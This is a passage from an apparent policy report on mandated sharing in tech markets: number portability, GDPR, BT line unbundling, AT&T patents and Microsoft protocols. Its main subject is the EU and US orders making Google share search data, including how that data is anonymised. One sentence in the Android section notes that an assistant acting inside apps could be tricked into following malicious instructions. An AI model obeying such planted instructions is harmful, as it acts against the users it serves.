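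Customers moved to better networks as well. Verizon had the highest quality scores and AT&T the lowest, and the two companies cut prices by almost the same percentage. Verizon's average market share in the cities studied rose by 1.3 percentage points, while AT&T's fell by 4.2 points. Portability can therefore increase concentration if the largest company also has the best product. If ChatGPT were the best chatbot, for example, easier switching could bring OpenAI more customers.

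Across countries, portability lowered average prices where switching companies took less than five days, but not where it took longer.

The Philippines passed its mobile number portability law in 2019, but the mobile companies didn't begin processing applications until September 2021. In the first three years, applications amounted to 0.05% of registered numbers, according to Olivo, Flores and Bañez (2025), in *Competition Impact Assessment of the Mobile Number Portability Act (RA No. 11202)*, a study for the country's competition regulator. Four-fifths of the mobile users they surveyed didn't know about the law. The companies were paying for capacity to transfer 10 million numbers a year but used less than 1% of it.

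Olivo and colleagues still conclude that the law made the companies compete harder, which is hard to believe with so few transfers. The threat of losing customers can make a company compete even if few leave, but the threat is weak when most customers don't know they can take their number with them.

### The right to move personal data

Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) extended portability from phone numbers to personal data. Since May 2018, people have been able to get the data they provided to a company in a machine-readable format and pass it to another company. The right applies where the company processes the data automatically under a contract or with the person's consent.

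The company normally has a month to respond. It has to send the data directly to a competitor only where this is technically feasible, and the competitor doesn't have to accept it. It is also unclear which data are covered. IAPP's *Data portability in the EU* reports that the Dutch and Slovenian regulators include the songs someone has played on a streaming service, while the French regulator includes purchase history.

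Few people seem to have used the right. CERRE's *Two years of GDPR* (2020) found little sign that people were exercising it or that companies were making it convenient, and the European Commission's review acknowledged that it was not fully used. In bidt's *Piggybacking data*, German researchers report low awareness among the people they surveyed. They also explain that a transfer requires both exporting data from one service and importing it into another, and they found no evidence that this was easy.

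Large companies don't appear to be the main obstacle to data portability. Syrmoudis, Mager and colleagues (2021), in *Data Portability between Online Services*, found that popular services complied with portability requests more often than less popular ones, the opposite of what they had expected. Large companies may simply have more staff to handle requests. They also risk little by exporting a file that no competitor can use.

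A transferred phone number works as soon as the new company activates it, but a file of old posts or playlists is useless until another company writes software to read it. Article 20 of the GDPR probably already entitles Europeans to the messages they have typed into a chatbot. A new portability mandate for AI would therefore add the most by making transfers immediate and requiring chatbot companies to accept them.

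### Access to telephone lines

Telephone line sharing resembles mandated API access because rivals depend on equipment that the incumbent still owns. In the UK, the former state monopoly BT owned the copper lines to about 28 million premises. Rivals could use them in two ways. Under "bit-stream" access, BT ran the connection and the rival sold it under its own brand. Under "local loop unbundling", the rival installed its own equipment in BT's local exchange, the building where an area's lines meet, and took control of the customer's line. Unbundling cost about £100,000 per exchange.

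*Unbundling the incumbent* (Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven, 2014) tracked all 5,587 exchanges from the end of 2005 to the end of 2009. The share with at least one unbundling rival rose from 12% to 36%, and by the end these rivals could reach about 85% of lines.

| Broadband provider | Market share, end of 2005 | Market share, end of 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| BT's own retail service | 26.0% | 24.7% |
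| Rivals using bit-stream access | 41.0% | 15.3% |
| Rivals using unbundled lines | 2.2% | 37.7% |
| Cable | 30.8% | 22.4% |

Most of the growth in unbundling came from rivals that would otherwise have used bit-stream access. Together, rivals on BT's network gained about 10 percentage points of retail share. BT's own share fell by only 1.3 points, while cable, which had its own network and no duty to share it, lost 8.4. The rivals helped by the mandate therefore gained more from BT's main independent competitor than from BT.

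Unbundling improved service. Rivals' unbundled lines were about 19% faster than BT's, while their bit-stream lines were about 17% slower. Some people alleged that BT deliberately slowed the bit-stream lines, but the difficulty of running a line jointly could also explain the gap. Unbundling let rivals control their own equipment and offer better service than BT, while bit-stream rivals could compete only on price.

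Unbundling slightly raised the proportion of lines with broadband in the early years, by up to 2.5 percentage points, but the gain disappeared as the market matured. Nardotto and colleagues had no price data, so they couldn't tell whether customers paid less.

Unbundling took off only after BT agreed in 2005 to put its local network into a separate division, Openreach. Rivals had repeatedly complained that BT discriminated against them. Nardotto and colleagues, writing in 2014, knew of no discrimination claims since the agreement.

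### AT&T's patents

Compulsory patent licensing is the closest precedent for a duty to share model weights, because in both cases rivals can use the technology without relying on the owner's equipment. In 1949 the US government sued to separate AT&T, whose Bell System ran most of the country's telephone service, from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment.

The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge and stay out of industries other than telecommunications. It could charge reasonable royalties for later patents. Companies that took licenses to those patents had to offer AT&T their own relevant patents on similar terms, as Competition Policy International (2019) explains.

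Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured the effect by counting how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's. They compared each Bell patent with patents from the same year and technology class that had received the same number of citations before the lawsuit. The two groups received similar numbers of citations until 1954, but Bell's patents received more in 1955, when companies could already anticipate the settlement.

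From 1955 to 1960, the average Bell patent received about 0.135 citations a year from other companies, 17% more than the expected 0.115. Citations from small, young companies and individual inventors rose by 32%, and those from everyone else by 6%. Citations from the four companies that already had licensing agreements with Bell, including General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, did not increase. This makes it more likely that the decree caused the rise.

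Almost none of the increase was in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Rivals could now use Bell's telephone patents, but they had no customers for their equipment because Bell's operating companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other companies' telephones. In the version Watzinger and colleagues published in 2020, the lasting increase in innovation is still confined to other industries.

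Compulsory licensing can work in the owner's main market if rivals can reach the customers. In 1975 the US government made Xerox license its copier patents. *Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation* (Mamrak, 2023) found that innovation in the copier industry then rose, mainly because Japanese companies began developing smaller desktop machines. Rivals could sell copiers to any office, whereas Bell was both the main seller and the main buyer of telephone equipment. After the government broke up the Bell System in the 1980s, patenting in Bell's technologies rose by about 19% relative to similar fields.

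Bell began to license the transistor in 1952, while the lawsuit that led to the 1956 decree was still running. It charged an advance of $25,000 and invited 40 companies to a nine-day course that included a factory visit. Citations to the transistor patents started rising in 1953 and didn't jump again when the decree made the patents free. Mayer-Schoenberger credits the free patents with helping to start Silicon Valley, but equal terms and technical help may have mattered more than a price of zero.

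### Microsoft's server protocols

Protocols are the rules that computers follow when they exchange information. In the early 2000s, makers of server software needed Microsoft's protocols so that office PCs running Windows could log in, share files and print through their servers as smoothly as through Microsoft's. A US court judgment in 2002 and a European Commission decision in 2004 required Microsoft to license these protocols.

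The Commission gave Microsoft 120 days to supply complete and accurate documentation on reasonable terms, but full compliance took more than three and a half years. In 2006 the Commission fined Microsoft €280.5 million because the documentation was still inadequate. In the United States, similar problems led the court to extend its supervision from 2007 to 2011.

Price was the other obstacle. Microsoft at first asked for 2.98% of a licensee's product revenue for the protocol information alone, and more for the related patents. A rival with €10 million in annual sales would have owed €298,000 a year. In October 2007 Microsoft replaced the 2.98% royalty with a single payment of €10,000. The Commission fined Microsoft €899 million for the earlier prices, and a court later reduced the fine to €860 million.

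The information proved useful once it was affordable. The developers of Samba, a free alternative to Microsoft's server software, obtained it in December 2007 and five years later released a version that could manage a network of Windows PCs. But the Commission estimated that Microsoft already had 60% or more of the market in 2004, and many businesses spent several more years building their systems around its servers before rivals had usable documents.

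### Does forced sharing discourage investment?

Incumbents argue that nobody will pay to build a network or develop a technology that competitors can use. Rivals may also stop building their own. Regulators reply that a company facing more competition has to invest to keep its customers.

Both arguments can be right. Suppose a network upgrade costs £100 million and would earn its owner £130 million if nobody else could use it. If the owner must share it, and rivals take £50 million of that but pay only £10 million in fees, the owner gets £90 million and loses money on the upgrade. If rivals pay £30 million, the owner gets £110 million and makes a profit. Even at the lower fee, the owner would upgrade if not upgrading meant losing £20 million of its existing profit to rivals.

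By the end of 2009, an average of 3.3 rivals had equipment in each of the UK's 2,011 unbundled exchanges. At £100,000 per rival in each exchange, they had invested about £660 million. BT's speeds were neither higher nor lower where it faced these rivals than elsewhere, so competition didn't prompt it to improve its service locally. But BT offered much the same service nationwide, so comparing areas wouldn't reveal any change in its investment across the whole country.

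Evidence from other countries is less favourable to sharing. Grajek and Röller studied telephone companies in 20 European countries over ten years and concluded in 2012 that access regulation reduced investment by both incumbents and individual entrants. Nardotto and colleagues object that national totals hide large differences between local markets. US regulators accepted much of the incumbents' case and removed line-sharing duties from new broadband networks in 2003.

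Free licensing did not noticeably reduce research at Bell. AT&T's research spending stayed at about 0.5% of its revenue from 1949 to 1960, and Bell Labs' staff grew from 6,000 to 12,000 between 1950 and 1960. Bell did shift its research towards telecommunications, the only business it could still enter. However, Bell was a regulated monopoly whose permitted profits depended on its costs, so it had little reason to economise on research. It could also charge for patents published after the decree. AI developers have no guaranteed return, and a duty that covered every future model would put more of their income at risk.

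### Cambridge Analytica and the limits of a contract

The best-known leak through an API came from access that Facebook gave voluntarily. It let outside developers build apps on its data because the apps made its site more attractive. Until 2015, many apps could collect information about a user's friends as well as the user.

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, used a personality quiz app to collect data for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. About 270,000 people installed the app and gave it permission to read their profiles. The app also collected data on their friends, bringing the total to up to 87 million people, or about 320 for every person who had agreed. Kogan violated Facebook's terms by passing data to Cambridge Analytica.

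Facebook could switch off the app, but it couldn't see or delete data that had already left its servers. After a newspaper exposed the transfer in December 2015, Facebook demanded that Kogan and Cambridge Analytica delete the data and accepted their written assurances that they had done so. In March 2018, newspapers reported that copies still existed, which Cambridge Analytica denied. US regulators fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 over its privacy failures.

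Open Banking has stronger controls, but a customer's consent doesn't cover the other people in her data. Bank statements name people who have sent her money, and chatbot histories can describe her family and colleagues. A mandate would also need to let providers quickly cut off a suspicious data recipient, without giving them an excuse to cut off competitors.

### When sharing removed the real bottleneck

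| Mandate | Closest form of AI access | What held rivals back | What weakened the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US mobile number portability | Data portability | Customers' reluctance to change numbers | No clear weakness |
| GDPR Article 20 | Data portability | Exported files that other services couldn't easily use | Slow transfers and no duty to import |
| UK line sharing | API access | The cost of duplicating BT's lines | Alleged discrimination, mainly before 2005 |
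| AT&T patent licences | Model weights | Outside telecommunications, the patents; within it, the lack of customers | Bell's control of equipment purchases |
| Microsoft protocol licences | Technical information needed to use an API | Poor compatibility with Windows PCs | Incomplete documents, high fees and delay |

Sharing helped most when rivals already had everything except the thing the law made available. American mobile companies had working networks and needed customers to be free to switch carriers. Electronics companies in the 1950s had their own markets and needed Bell's inventions. Telephone manufacturers got the same inventions but gained almost nothing. An AI developer with a good model but few customers is closer to the telephone manufacturers, and a licence to someone else's weights wouldn't give it access to the users of Gmail or Office.

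Incumbents can also comply with a duty to share in ways that make it less useful. Even Bell, which had proposed compulsory licensing, appears to have slowed its patent applications in 1955 so that some patents would miss the cutoff for free licensing. A regulator can set a price and a deadline fairly easily, but it needs technical staff and continuous monitoring to judge whether documentation is complete or a connection is unnecessarily slow.

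Slow compliance would do more damage in AI than it did in server software. According to Menlo Ventures' surveys, Google's share of business spending on model APIs more than halved between 2025 and 2026. If an AI developer took as long to comply as Microsoft did, its rivals would get access to models that most customers had stopped using.

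## What are regulators making Google share with AI rivals?

The EU and the United States have both ordered Google to share search data with competitors, including AI companies. Search matters to chatbots because many of them look up web pages before they answer, a step called grounding. A chatbot with weak search can miss recent news or rely on a poor source even if its language model is excellent. The EU order covers data about what people search for and click on. The US order covers that data too, along with finished search results and data about Google's index of the web. Neither order requires Google to share the language models behind Gemini, its chatbot.

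### The dataset that almost nobody bought

Article 6(11) of the EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to give other search engines its ranking, query, click and view data on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, after anonymising its users' personal data. Google began offering a dataset in March 2024. It attracted one licensee, which bought only a small sample, according to *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026), an account of the Commission's reasoning by the marketing trade publication PPC Land.

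The main problem was how Google protected privacy. Google shared a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months, and it applied a second threshold to individual results. Together, these rules removed 90% to 100% of distinct queries but only 30% to 40% of all searches, because people often repeat popular queries. The Commission gives these figures as ranges to protect business secrets. Francis and Dewes (2026), in *A Counterproposal to Google's Approach to Anonymizing Search Data*, put the losses at more than 99% of distinct queries and about 42% of searches.

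Rivals most need data on rare queries. A small search engine gets enough weather searches to learn which results people like, but it may never have received a particular question about a bus route. Even at Google, 15% of each day's queries are new.

Sequences of searches are useful too. Damien Desfontaines, in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*, describes typing "grand prix", leaving the results within two seconds and then typing "grand prix attack", which is a chess opening. From many such sequences, a search engine can learn that "grand prix" doesn't always mean motor racing.

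Google's data was also old and expensive. It came out once a quarter and was 4.5 months old on average. A full quarter cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million, depending on the buyer's revenue from search. AI chatbot providers couldn't buy it, because Google didn't accept that chatbots were search engines.

### Which chatbots qualify

The Commission's decision of 16 July 2026 specified what Google must do to comply with the law. It didn't find a violation, and it imposed no fine.

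Google argued that chatbots are virtual assistants. The Commission replied that the search component of a chatbot crawls, indexes and ranks web pages much like any search engine, so a chatbot that offers web search can apply. It said that ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral Vibe have innovative language models but are worse than Google's chatbots at finding things on the web.

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists the other conditions. An applicant must have averaged at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU during the previous year. It must also have offered search there for two years or, if it is less than two years old, raised more than €50 million. Google can reject companies that are under EU sanctions or controlled by a country that poses a serious cybersecurity or data protection risk.

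One sign of such a risk is a law that makes companies report software flaws to the state before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has had a law like this since 2021, so Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot may struggle to qualify.

Google must make the first assessment of its own competitors. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*, a legal commentary that welcomes much of the decision, calls this inappropriate because governments normally make such security judgments, using intelligence and diplomacy. It also objects that the investment test could exclude a technically excellent newcomer with little money.

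### What Google must share, and how it anonymises the data

The dataset should match what Google collects to improve its own search engine, except for what anonymisation removes. For each search, it includes the query, the results and their positions, the user's clicks, and roughly how long the user looked at each result. It also covers the AI-written answers in Google's results and the first query in each conversation in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. The Commission decided that Gemini, the Google product that competes most directly with ChatGPT, also gives users access to Google Search, but it postponed the rules for sharing Gemini's data.

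The Commission describes three main steps of anonymisation.

1. **Separate the searches from the people.** Google removes usernames, IP addresses, exact times and other identifying details, so that a recipient can't assemble one person's search history. AOL failed to do this in 2006, when it published logs that gave each user a number instead of a name. Journalists identified people by reading all the searches under one number. Google can link at most three searches, and only when the user was refining the same query.
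2. **Remove rare terms and very long queries.** Google deletes a search unless more than 50 signed-in users have searched for every word, name, address or number in it. It also deletes queries longer than 95% of the unique queries in the same language. This removes most passwords and passport numbers, as well as documents that someone pasted into the search box by accident.
3. **Hide each user in a group.** At least 1,000 signed-in users must have searched that day in the same language, on the same type of device and in the same region. If they didn't, Google replaces the region with the country. If the group is still too small, it deletes the search. This technique is known as k-anonymity, where k is the minimum size of the group.

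Under these rules, Google removes between 10% and 20% of unique queries for containing rare terms, instead of 90% to 100%.

### How privacy protection costs usefulness

An example shows why the choice of frequency threshold matters so much. Suppose 1,000 people each make one search. Ten popular queries are searched 65 times each, and the other 350 searches are all different, for a total of 360 unique queries. Of the 350 rare queries, 300 contain only words that more than 50 people have used.

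| Rule | Searches kept | Unique queries kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 360 |
| At least 30 people typed the whole query | 650 (65%) | 10 (3%) |
| More than 50 people used every word in it | 950 (95%) | 310 (86%) |

The second rule has a higher threshold but keeps 31 times as many unique queries, because people combine common words in many different ways. It still loses some harmless searches, since Google has to delete rare spare-part numbers along with the parcel-tracking numbers they resemble.

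It can also keep a revealing search. Every word in "pregnant headteacher kinsale redundancy rights" is common enough to pass, but a reader who knows the small Irish town of Kinsale might guess who typed it. Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* points out this weakness in the final rules: a query made entirely of common words can still be unique, though a unique query doesn't necessarily identify anyone.

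Grouping has a different drawback. The Commission's April 2026 draft set the minimum group at 50 users, and the final decision raised it to 1,000. The next table applies both thresholds to invented numbers of users in south-west Ireland.

| Language and device | Users in the region | Users in the country | Location shared if k = 50 | Location shared if k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, phone | 40,000 | 900,000 | Region | Region |
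| Polish, desktop | 300 | 2,500 | Region | Country |
| Latvian, tablet | 10 | 90 | Country | None; search deleted |

With the higher threshold, a rival can still learn which dentists English speakers around Cork choose. It can also learn which dentists Polish speakers on desktop computers chose, but not where in Ireland those users were, and it learns nothing from the Latvian speakers. The Commission calculates that 95% of users have the same details as at least 29,000 others, so the loss falls mainly on small language communities, which new search engines may already serve badly.

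Google proposed replacing each rare query with the most similar common one. This would have protected the searcher's privacy but changed the query's meaning. In an example from the decision, "bus from dundrum to red cow" became "dundrum to red cow", so a rival would no longer know that the person wanted a bus.

### The price, the delay and the limits on use

Google can charge the extra cost of supplying the data plus a reasonable return, which can't exceed its average cost of capital. It had wanted a price based on what the data is worth, which it estimated at as much as $20–25 billion, but there is no obvious market price to copy. Google may add a further margin for very large recipients, meaning those with a market value of at least €75 billion or EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years.

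Recipients split the one-off costs based on how many companies come forward in the first six months. If preparing the dataset cost €20 million, ten early applicants would owe €2 million each, but two would owe €10 million each. Companies that join later pay the same share, so weak early interest could keep the price high for everyone.

The data arrives in daily batches, at least seven days after the searches. Each recipient can have access for up to five years. The Commission says the delay and the time limit encourage companies to develop their own search technology instead of relying on Google's.

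Recipients can use the data only to improve search. For a chatbot, that includes training the system that finds and ranks web pages for its answers, but not the general-purpose language model that writes them. The decision also bans using the data for advertising, consumer profiling or systematically copying Google's results.

To enforce these limits, recipients must keep the data in a separate computing environment, where they can't combine it with other records, and delete it within 13 months. They must also test that any model they train on the data doesn't repeat people's searches. An independent auditor checks the controls before the first delivery, again within six months and then every year, whereas Facebook relied on a written assurance from Cambridge Analytica.

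The limit on training will be harder to audit than the limit on storage. An auditor can inspect the separate environment and the list of models trained there. It is harder to tell whether a developer later trains its main model on answers that its improved search system helped produce, or whether that would count as a breach.

### Could a recipient identify people?

Google's main evidence against the plan came from a test of its anonymisation. A Google scientist told the Commission that the company's team had identified users in less than two hours from data anonymised under the April draft, according to The Next Web's *Google's top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU its data-sharing plan can be reversed*.

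The Commission replied that the exercise lasted at least two months and used 10 to 15 engineers, outside experts and a lot of computing power. Google also tested the data without the contracts, access controls and logs that would restrict a real recipient, and it selected the worst cases it could find. Google didn't show that an attacker could choose a particular person and find their searches, identify the author of a search picked at random, or identify large numbers of people with simple methods. The Commission uses those three tests to decide whether the technical steps leave too much risk.

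These replies are more convincing about the risk to the average user than to an unlucky few. A method can pass all three tests and still reveal some people's pregnancies or illnesses, and the rarity of such exposure doesn't reduce the harm to them. In one week of European data, Google found about 2,400 queries containing a name and an exact address. The Commission noted that this count was from before the filter for rare terms was applied, and that many of the addresses could have been doctors' offices or other businesses.

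Desfontaines, who advised the Commission on anonymisation and used to lead a consulting team on the subject at Google, thinks most of Google's findings fell within the acceptable risk but some didn't. PPC Land reports that the Commission's team responded by using larger regions, raising the minimum group size and removing more of the data on adverts.

The Commission's own experts tried to link separate searches to the same person. In groups of 1,000 queries, they were right as little as 10% of the time when the searches were on similar topics, and barely did better than chance when the topics were unrelated. Google found that their report gave a success rate of 20% for very similar queries in groups of 5,000, when the true figure was about 50%. The Commission called this a clerical error. The error matters less than it would for unrelated queries, because linking near-identical ones reveals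 little about a person, but it weakens confidence in a report that a court may have to rely on.

Differential privacy adds random noise to guarantee mathematically that the published data would look almost the same with or without any one person in it. Desfontaines says using it would have made the data far less useful for improving search. *Search Data, Privacy, and the Limits of Heuristics*, by Lison, Sánchez and Stalla-Bourdillon, criticised the April draft for relying on rules of thumb.

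Much of the remaining dispute is legal. Google says that anonymisation must make identification practically impossible before the data leaves its servers, and that a contract can't make up for a technical weakness. The Commission lets contracts and audits cover the risk left after anonymisation. It also protects only the person who typed the query, so a search for someone else's name can stay in the dataset. Wolters Kluwer disagrees with this reading and argues that the DMA shouldn't apply a lower standard than the EU's general data protection law.

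*A Single Standard for Anonymisation* (2026), from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, stresses that users neither start nor approve this kind of sharing. That is the main difference from Open Banking, where a customer chooses which company receives her data. Olejnik, in *The European Commission is turning Google Search into a privacy and national-security risk*, objected to the April draft because it would send users' searches to unspecified companies that they had no control over. The final decision tightens the eligibility rules, but users still have no say.

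Other outsiders wanted the Commission to go ahead. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026), a research centre at Georgetown University, called the draft an important first step and suggested improvements to its scope and anonymisation. Some of the opposition wasn't independent of Google, which contacted more than 60 organisations and individuals about the consultation and confirmed that it had paid several respondents.

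Google also objects that rivals could use the data to imitate its rankings and profit from its investment. The Commission replies that Google does not have to share its algorithms and that the law explicitly covers ranking data. Wolters Kluwer raises a different concern, that Google has a reason to deliver the data late or make it less useful, as Microsoft did with its server protocols. A patent owner that charges a high price for licences wants more licensees, but Google will earn almost nothing from this data and will strengthen its competitors by supplying it.

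### Access to Android phones

On the same day, the Commission ordered Google to open features of its Android operating system to competing AI assistants. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that users will be able to start their preferred assistant by voice, as they can with "Hey Google", and have it book a taxi or suggest replies in a chat app. About 60% of EU users have an Android device, and the changes should reach them from July 2027. This order addresses how rival assistants reach users, which access to search data does not improve. It also creates a different security risk, because an assistant that can act inside other apps can do more damage if someone tricks it into following malicious instructions. The Commission says the measures include strong safeguards, but *Google Appeals European Commission's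 DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) reports Google's claim that they weaken vital security protections.

### The US judgment

The American order penalizes Google for breaking the law. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising through exclusive agreements that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains that Mehta included AI products because chatbots had come to threaten traditional search engines, and Google shouldn't be able to extend its dominance to them. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying companies such as Apple for default placement.

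The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), dated 5 December, first requires Google to share data about its index. For every web page in the index, a competitor receives the address, the dates when Google first saw and last visited the page, a spam score and a few other labels, but not the page's contents. The competitor can use this data to decide where to send its own crawler and which pages to avoid, but it still has to do the crawling itself.

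Google must also share the user data behind two of its ranking systems, GLUE and RankEmbed, at least twice. The court will decide how often Google must share it once it sees how useful the data remains with privacy protections in place. Google doesn't have to disclose its algorithms, its ranking signals or any "post-trained" large language models, meaning those trained further after initial training on a large body of text. A competitor can therefore train its own ranking model on the data but can't demand a copy of Google's.

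Competitors pay the marginal cost of the data, which is Google's cost of supplying one more copy. In principle, this is slightly cheaper than the EU price, which includes a return on capital.

Google must also provide syndication, in which a competitor sends a user's query to Google through an API and shows the results in its own service. This lets a newcomer offer good search immediately. In the first year, syndication can cover up to 40% of a competitor's US queries, and the cap then falls over five years at a pace the court will set. A company with 100 million US queries a year could send Google 40 million that year. It can choose which queries to send, so it could answer the easy ones itself and use Google for obscure ones.

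Only queries from human users in the United States qualify for syndication, and "synthetic" queries are excluded. The exclusion stops a competitor from sending millions of automatic queries to copy Google's results. But the judgment doesn't define "synthetic", and a chatbot often turns a person's question into several searches. If those searches don't qualify, syndication will be much less useful to AI companies than to ordinary search engines.

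To receive any of this, a company must become a "Qualified Competitor". It has to meet data security standards, accept regular audits, show a plan to invest and compete in search or search advertising, and pose no risk to US national security. The federal and state governments that brought the case decide which companies qualify, with advice from a committee of five technical experts.

Each company must also qualify again every year. Google proposed this, and the governments called it unnecessary red tape. Mehta agreed with Google because audits review past conduct, so the data may already be in the wrong hands by the time one uncovers a problem. He expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to have no difficulty qualifying.

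### How the two orders compare

| | EU decision | US judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Search engines and chatbots with web search, above a minimum size | Search engines, search advertisers and chatbots that answer general questions |
| Who vets them | Google, then an independent auditor; the Commission can exempt Google on public security grounds | Federal and state governments, with a technical committee |
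| What Google shares | Queries, results, rankings and users' behaviour | Index data, user data from two ranking systems, search results and search adverts |
| Permitted AI uses | Improving a chatbot's search and grounding; no training of general-purpose models | Serving users through a chatbot; no explicit ban on training |
| What Google keeps | Algorithms, users' accounts and search histories, and the links in adverts | Algorithms, ranking signals and post-trained language models |
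| Price | Extra cost plus a capped return | Marginal cost for data; for results, terms no worse than other customers get |
| Timing | Daily batches, at least seven days old | User data at least twice; results in real time |
| Time limit | Five years for each recipient | Six years for the judgment; five years for syndication, with a falling cap |

The US order gives competitors more immediate help, but the EU order provides data more regularly. The two orders also differ on AI training. The US licence must limit use of the data to serving users through a search engine, search adverts or an AI product. A developer could argue that training its chatbot serves the chatbot's users, but the detailed licence could rule that out.

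The cap on syndication falls each year, which gives a company a reason to build its own index while it still has help. This addresses a weakness of older mandates, such as the one that let broadband companies keep reselling BT's connections instead of installing their own equipment. If the cap falls too quickly, the company may lose good results before it can replace them. The EU's five-year limit provides a similar incentive but ends the help abruptly.

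Tapering works best for access through an API, because the provider can reduce the supply. It works less well for data, because a recipient keeps what its models have learned even after it deletes the records. A government that wanted to give AI developers temporary access to a stronger competitor's model could use a similar cap, but only if the model stayed on its owner's servers.

### The appeals and the first results

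Google has appealed both orders. It appealed the US order in January 2026 and asked to postpone the data sharing until the appeal is over. PC Gamer's *People use Google because they want to, not because they're forced to* reports that Google argued the sharing would cause irreparable harm by giving competitors access to vast amounts of proprietary information. In October, Google argued on appeal that competition on the merits never breaks antitrust law, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

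The governments have appealed too, because they want the court to reconsider a ban on Google's payments to Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Both sides asked the appeals court for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. But the court hadn't set a date when the US Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) on 21 October.

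The details of the American order are also in dispute. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google complained to the trial court that the governments' proposed measures go beyond what the judge ordered. Once the governments settle the privacy and security safeguards for the user data, Google has up to six months to put them in place.

In Europe, Google challenged the search and Android decisions at the General Court in Luxembourg on 29 September 2026, as The News International reported in *Google challenges EU orders to open android and search data to rivals* (2026). It also asked the court to suspend the search order while the case continues, according to the same newspaper's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). Unless the court agrees, Google must start sharing data in January 2027.

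Google's warning of irreversible harm, reported in Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026), has some basis, because nobody can make competitors forget what they have learned if Google wins. Waiting for the appeal also has a downside, because it can take years, during which Google would keep collecting data that its competitors can't get.

It is too early to measure how either order affects competition. Google still has about 90% of the EU search market. An earlier set of DMA measures moved about six million EU users to Firefox without noticeably changing that share, according to a University of Antwerp analysis cited in PPC Land's *EU forces 90% dominant Google to share its search data*.

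A clear fall in Google's share after 2027 would be hard to attribute to the orders, because people may be moving from search engines to chatbots anyway. OpenAI, which already leads the consumer chatbot market by most measures, is among the companies best able to pay for the audits and use the data. The orders could therefore make search less concentrated while strengthening the largest chatbot. The Commission is due to evaluate its decision by July 2028, when the first recipients will have had the data for 18 months at most.

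## Would shared training data help new AI developers, and what could leak?

The EU's search decision lets AI companies use Google's data to improve how their chatbots search, but not to train general-purpose models. A broader access mandate could drop that restriction and make the largest developers share the data they train on. Newcomers can already download or buy much of this data, so the benefit to them depends on whether the mandate covers data they can't already get.

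### Four kinds of training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from public web text. Anyone can crawl the web, and some large collections of cleaned-up pages are free to download. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained a set of models on 550 billion tokens, most from one of these collections. The leading developers prepare their own versions but disclose little about them, as Zheng (2025) points out in *Antitrust in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. A data-sharing mandate could help new developers most by giving them pages that the leaders copied before publishers began to block crawlers.

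Licensed works include books, news archives and forum posts. Google agreed in 2024 to pay the discussion site Reddit a reported $60 million a year for access to its posts. A newcomer with enough money can usually make a similar deal. But a licence to train on a text rarely allows the developer to share it, so a mandate to share the data would have to override the rights of publishers and authors as well as the developer's.

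Users' conversations and corrections are much harder to buy. They show what people ask for and where the model fails, as when a programmer replies that the code it wrote doesn't run. A newcomer can pay people to write questions and rate answers, but those people may not ask what real customers would. A mandate could reach consumer chats through portability or bulk data sharing. It would reach less of the business market, because OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to train on API customers' data by default.

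The fourth kind is material created for training, which includes synthetic data (text written by a model) and practice tasks for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. A coding task, for example, comes with tests that the code must pass. Developers build these tasks or buy them from specialist companies. In 2025, Anthropic's leaders reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on such tasks in a year.

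| Kind of data | Who holds it | Can money buy it? | Could a mandate reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Anyone who crawls the web | Much of it is free | Yes, but newcomers need it least |
| Licensed works | Publishers and authors, with copies at developers | Yes, unless a deal is exclusive | Only by overriding copyright or with the owners' consent |
| Conversations and corrections | Companies that run chatbots | Rarely; paid raters are a partial substitute | Yes for consumers, less so for businesses |
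| Synthetic data and practice tasks | Developers and their suppliers | Yes | Yes, but it could discourage companies from making them |

### How a lead in user data can grow

The economic case for sharing user data owes a lot to Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*. In their model, two companies take turns investing in quality, and customers move towards the better product. Each company's customers generate data that makes its next improvement cheaper. Improving quality by an amount x costs:

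$$c(x,D)=\frac{\gamma x^2}{2}+\alpha x(1-D)$$

D is the company's market share, γ is the ordinary difficulty of innovation, and α measures how much user data matters. Suppose γ is 1, α is 0.5, and each company looks only one period ahead. A company with 70% of the market invests 0.35, while its rival with 30% invests 0.15. The leader pulls further ahead, which brings it more data and widens the gap. Eventually the rival gives up, and the leader cuts its investment because it no longer has a competitor.

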